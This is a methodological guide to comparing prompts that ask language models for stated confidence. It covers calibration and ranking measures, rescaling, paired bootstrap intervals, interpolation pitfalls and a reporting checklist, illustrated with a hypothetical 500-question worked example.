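1. State the use. If readers will see the confidence as a probability, its level has to be right, so ECE and the Brier score matter most. If it only decides which answers a person reviews, its order matters most, so AUROC comes first.
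2. Collect labelled questions that resemble the expected ones in topic, format and difficulty, and fix the rule for what counts as a right answer.
3. Divide the questions into three parts, for fitting corrections, comparing prompts and a final test. Keep related questions, such as several about one document, in the same part.
4. Shortlist three or four prompts. A one-stage prompt with one guess is a cheap baseline, and a two-guess prompt is a sensible rival.
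5. Write at least three paraphrases of each prompt without changing the scale, the number of guesses or the order of answer and confidence.
6. Run every version on the same questions. Record accuracy, ECE, AUROC, the Brier score, the share of unreadable replies and the tokens spent.
7. Compare the prompts with a paired bootstrap, which estimates how much of a difference could be due to the choice of questions.
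8. Run the chosen prompt once on the final test set. The winner of a comparison has usually had some luck on the comparison questions, so its results there tend to be too good.

The grading rule in step 2 can change the results as much as the prompt does. Kim and Kang first accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, then required an exact match. Mean accuracy over 15 combinations of model and dataset fell from 49% to 39%. Stated confidence was above accuracy in all 15, so the stricter rule alone made the models look about 10 percentage points more overconfident.

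Replies that the scoring program can't read can also distort a comparison. When Kim and Kang asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, only 26% of Llama 3 8B's replies contained the label "Probability:" that their program required, versus at least 99% for each of the other four models. The experimenter should decide how to treat such replies before seeing any results. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. They gave each unreadable reply a confidence of 0.5, then checked that leaving these replies out did not change their conclusions.

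Asking for a confidence increases token use by a smaller proportion when the model reasons first. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, counted input and output tokens for Qwen3-32B. Without reasoning, a prompt for a label and a confidence used 1.7 times as many tokens as a prompt for the label alone, and a two-guess prompt used 2.3 times as many. With reasoning, the ratios were 1.2 and 1.6, because the reasoning takes up much of the total.

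### What rescaling does to the choice

The labelled questions needed to test a prompt can also be used to correct confidences that are too high or too low overall, which often removes most of a prompt's advantage. The table shows Tian and colleagues' results on SciQ before and after temperature scaling.

| Model | ECE, one guess | ECE, four guesses | Brier score after scaling, one guess / four guesses |
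|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.234 → 0.084 | 0.065 → 0.051 | 0.214 / 0.209 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 → 0.084 | 0.056 → 0.059 | 0.165 / 0.185 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 → 0.103 | 0.151 → 0.057 | 0.247 / 0.226 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 → 0.054 | 0.048 → 0.052 | 0.201 / 0.216 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.196 → 0.053 | 0.105 → 0.043 | 0.239 / 0.229 |

For GPT-3.5, asking for four guesses instead of one lowers ECE by 0.169. Keeping the one-guess prompt and scaling its confidences, with the scaling fitted on about 200 labelled questions, lowers ECE by 0.150. After scaling, the four-guess prompt still has the lower ECE for every model, but its advantage shrinks from 0.09–0.17 to 0.002–0.046. For GPT-4 and Claude 2, the one-guess prompt then has the better Brier score, which also reflects accuracy and discrimination.

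Scaling can reverse which of two prompts has the lower ECE. On TruthfulQA, asking for four guesses gave a lower ECE than asking for two before scaling, but a higher one afterwards, for every model except Claude 2. A user who plans to use scaling should therefore compare the prompts after applying it.

If a prompt's single-answer confidences separate right answers from wrong ones poorly, rescaling them does not help, because Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing correction, such as temperature scaling, leaves AUROC unchanged. But rescaling the confidences for a whole list of guesses and making them sum to 1 again can change how confidences rank across questions, as can dividing each confidence by the total.

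The cap on extreme confidences also affects the fit. A wrong answer whose confidence is capped at 0.99 adds 4.6 to the log-likelihood penalty, while one capped at 0.999999, the limit Afrin and Shihab use, adds 13.8. A few confident mistakes therefore have more influence on b under the looser cap, so the cap should be the same for every prompt.

A correction fitted for one prompt may not suit another. Kim and Kang fitted corrections to token probabilities read under one prompt, then applied them to the same answers under a second prompt. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted to the second prompt, on average by between 0.05 and 0.15. They did not repeat this test with stated confidence, but the same reasoning applies because a correction describes how one particular set of numbers relates to accuracy.

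A change of task or model can cause the same problem. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on the related GSMHard problems, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. A correction fitted on Qwen substantially worsened Llama's calibration on GSM8K. Afrin and Shihab found that corrections fitted on another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for corrections fitted on only 16 labelled answers from the task itself. The two sets of corrections used different formulas, one with two parameters and the other with one, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks correlated only weakly with how badly a transferred correction did, so similar accuracy is little reassurance that a correction will transfer well.

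### An example with 500 questions

Suppose a team has 900 labelled questions and uses 100 for fitting, 500 for comparison and 300 for the final test. It compares a one-guess prompt with a two-guess prompt on the 500 questions, and the model gives only two different confidence values with each prompt.

| Prompt | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.95 | 300 | 234 (78%) |
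| One guess | 0.85 | 200 | 116 (58%) |
| Two guesses | 0.80 | 250 | 205 (82%) |
| Two guesses | 0.60 | 250 | 140 (56%) |

On the 100 fitting questions, b is 0.37 for the one-guess prompt and 1 for the two-guess prompt. One-guess confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 therefore become 0.75 and 0.66, while the two-guess confidences don't change.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE, raw → scaled | AUROC | Brier score, raw → scaled |
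|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 70% | 0.21 → 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.247 → 0.203 |
| Two guesses | 69% | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.198 → 0.198 |

If the team wrongly applied the one-guess correction to the two-guess confidences, their ECE would rise from 0.03 to 0.11.

The two-guess prompt has an AUROC 0.04 higher. To see whether this could be chance, the team runs a paired bootstrap, following the recipe of Kim and Kang:

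1. Make a table with one row per question. Each row holds the confidence and the result (right or wrong) under both prompts.
2. Draw 500 rows at random with replacement. Some questions appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Compute AUROC for each prompt on these rows and subtract one from the other. Do the same for the other measures.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 differences for each measure.
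5. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The rest span the 95% interval.

Suppose the interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −0.01 to 0.08. It includes zero, so the team can't say that the two-guess prompt ranks answers better. The interval for the difference in raw ECE, 0.13 to 0.22, is well above zero.

Drawing whole rows narrows the interval because a question that is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under the other, so much of the sampling noise cancels in the difference. If the team drew separate samples for the two prompts, the interval for the AUROC difference would widen to about −0.03 to 0.10. Even the paired interval is wide for comparing similar prompts. The team would need roughly 2,500 questions to detect a difference of 0.02.

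*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* notes that intervals for ECE may be asymmetric, because resampling changes which answers fall into each bin. ECE also can't fall below zero, so resampling tends to push a very low value up.

The team then writes two more wordings of each prompt and runs them on the same questions.

| Wording | AUROC, one guess | AUROC, two guesses |
|---|---|---|
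| First | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Third | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The three wordings of the two-guess prompt differ by up to 0.07, while the means of the one-guess and two-guess prompts differ by only 0.01. The original gain of 0.04 therefore came from one particular wording and is little evidence that asking for two guesses helps. A team that had tested only the second wording would have preferred the one-guess prompt.

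The bootstrap above does not measure this source of variation because it keeps the wording fixed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study of models that control robots, resampled 20 rephrasings of each instruction with replacement and recomputed the calibration measure each time. Resampling only three wordings can give just ten combinations, so showing all three results is more informative.

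Rewording a prompt doesn't always have a large effect. When Zong and colleagues reworded a prompt for GPT-4o mini on PopQA, the 95% intervals for the Brier score overlapped and ECE changed only slightly. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two wordings are equivalent, though, because a paired comparison on the same questions can detect smaller differences.

The choice now depends on how the team will use the confidence scores. If it needs a probability and can't maintain a correction, the two-guess prompt is clearly better, provided its ECE stays low under the other wordings. If it can rescale, the cheaper one-guess prompt is enough because the two Brier scores are almost equal. If staff can check only 100 of the 500 answers, the team needs a ranking, and staff would draw the 100 at random from the lower confidence group. On average they would find 42 errors with the one-guess prompt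 and 44 with the two-guess prompt, compared with about 30 if they ignored confidence.

### How a few distinct values can reverse a ranking

Real models also use few confidence values. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to label the 872 movie reviews in SST-2 as positive or negative and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values and gave 95 in more than half of its replies.

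This limits the thresholds a user can set. Rejecting 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate, and the next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. A user who needed 98% accuracy had to reject another 16% of the labels because the first threshold was a tenth of a percentage point short. Averaging over the digits the model might have written, which requires access to token probabilities, produced 630 distinct values on the same dataset. With these values, rejecting 28.1% of the labels was enough to reach 98% accuracy.

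When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, area measures also become a problem, because the result depends on how the curve is interpolated between thresholds. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of rejected answers and computed the area under the curve, a measure closely related to selective-accuracy AUC. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the user rejects everything. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between two thresholds, as if the user could reach every point on it. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy of the last threshold until the next one.

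The difference is largest for the least informative confidences. Suppose a model gets six of ten answers right and gives all ten the same confidence. Linear interpolation draws a line from the conventional starting value of 1 to 0.6, for an area of 0.80, while stepwise interpolation gives 0.60. Suppose another prompt produces ten different confidences, and the answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong. The area is then 0.77 with linear interpolation and 0.75 with stepwise interpolation. Linear interpolation therefore gives a higher area to the useless constant confidence than to the partly informative ones.

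The same thing happened in the real comparison. The table gives each method's area, averaged over four classification datasets, with its rank in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, linear → stepwise | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, linear → stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four replies | 0.808 (1) → 0.683 (5) | 0.814 (1) → 0.703 (4) |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 (2) → 0.713 (4) | 0.801 (2) → 0.771 (3) |
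| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.757 (3) → 0.731 (2) | 0.795 (4) → 0.775 (2) |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4) → 0.734 (1) | 0.795 (3) → 0.790 (1) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) → 0.723 (3) | – |

Switching from linear to stepwise interpolation moved agreement among replies from best to worst on both models. Agreement can take only a few values, so it had gained the most from linear interpolation. The better of the two single-reply prompts also changed, from one stated confidence to two guesses. AUROC supports the stepwise order for these prompts. On Qwen3-32B, it was 0.573 for agreement, 0.661 for one stated confidence and 0.689 for two guesses.

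The error is easy to make because the general "auc" function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, joins points with straight lines. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the error in the public code of several earlier studies. They recommend stepwise interpolation for all such comparisons.

### Signs of a bad prompt

A pilot run on 50 to 100 questions is often enough to reject a prompt before the full comparison.

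- Nearly all replies have the same value. If a model is right 70% of the time and gives 95% of its answers the same confidence, its AUROC can't exceed 0.58, even if every one of the other answers is wrong and gets a lower number.
- Confidence does not fall on harder questions. Yang and colleagues found that confidence stayed high while accuracy ranged from about 0.9 on the easiest dataset to 0.5 on the hardest. They also measured how far the distribution of confidences on each dataset differed from the distribution over all datasets. A value near zero means the model states much the same numbers whatever the difficulty. A high value doesn't prove that confidence moved in the right direction, so the average confidence on easy and hard questions is worth comparing too.
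- The replies repeat scores from the worked examples. An experimenter can change the example scores, say from 47% to 43%, and run the same questions again. If the replies follow the change, the model is copying.

The model can also cause the first two signs. If they appear with every prompt on the shortlist, rewording is unlikely to help, and it may be better to estimate confidence from the agreement among several replies or to use a different model.

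### What to report

Kim and Kang's checklist is for studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities. Three of its items concern only the token probabilities. The table adapts the other items to a comparison of prompts and adds items based on the problems described above.

| Item | What to state | From the checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text of every wording, model version, date and sampling settings | Yes, except model version and date |
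| Correctness | Answer format and the rule for a right answer | Yes |
| Measures | AUROC next to ECE, with accuracy and the Brier score | AUROC and ECE only |
| Calculation | Method and bins for ECE; interpolation for area measures | ECE only |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the differences between prompts | Yes |
| Supplied answers | Source and exact text, if the model rates an answer it is given | Yes |
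| Wordings | Results for each paraphrase, not just the best | No |
| Replies | Share of unreadable replies and refusals, and how they were scored | No |
| Distinct values | Number of values used and the share at the most common one | No |
| Rescaling | Formula, cap, fitting questions, and results before and after | No |
| Cost | Input and output tokens per question | No |

The ECE method is worth stating but usually matters less than the other items. When Kim and Kang replaced ten-bin ECE with three alternatives, the average difference between stated confidence and token probabilities changed by at most 0.027.

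Under AUROC, changing the prompt used to read the token probabilities reversed the ranking of the two measures in 13 of 20 settings, but the paired intervals supported only 8 of these reversals. A report should call one prompt better than another only when the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. It should also state how many comparisons were made, because in twenty comparisons of equally good prompts, about one 95% interval will exclude zero by chance.
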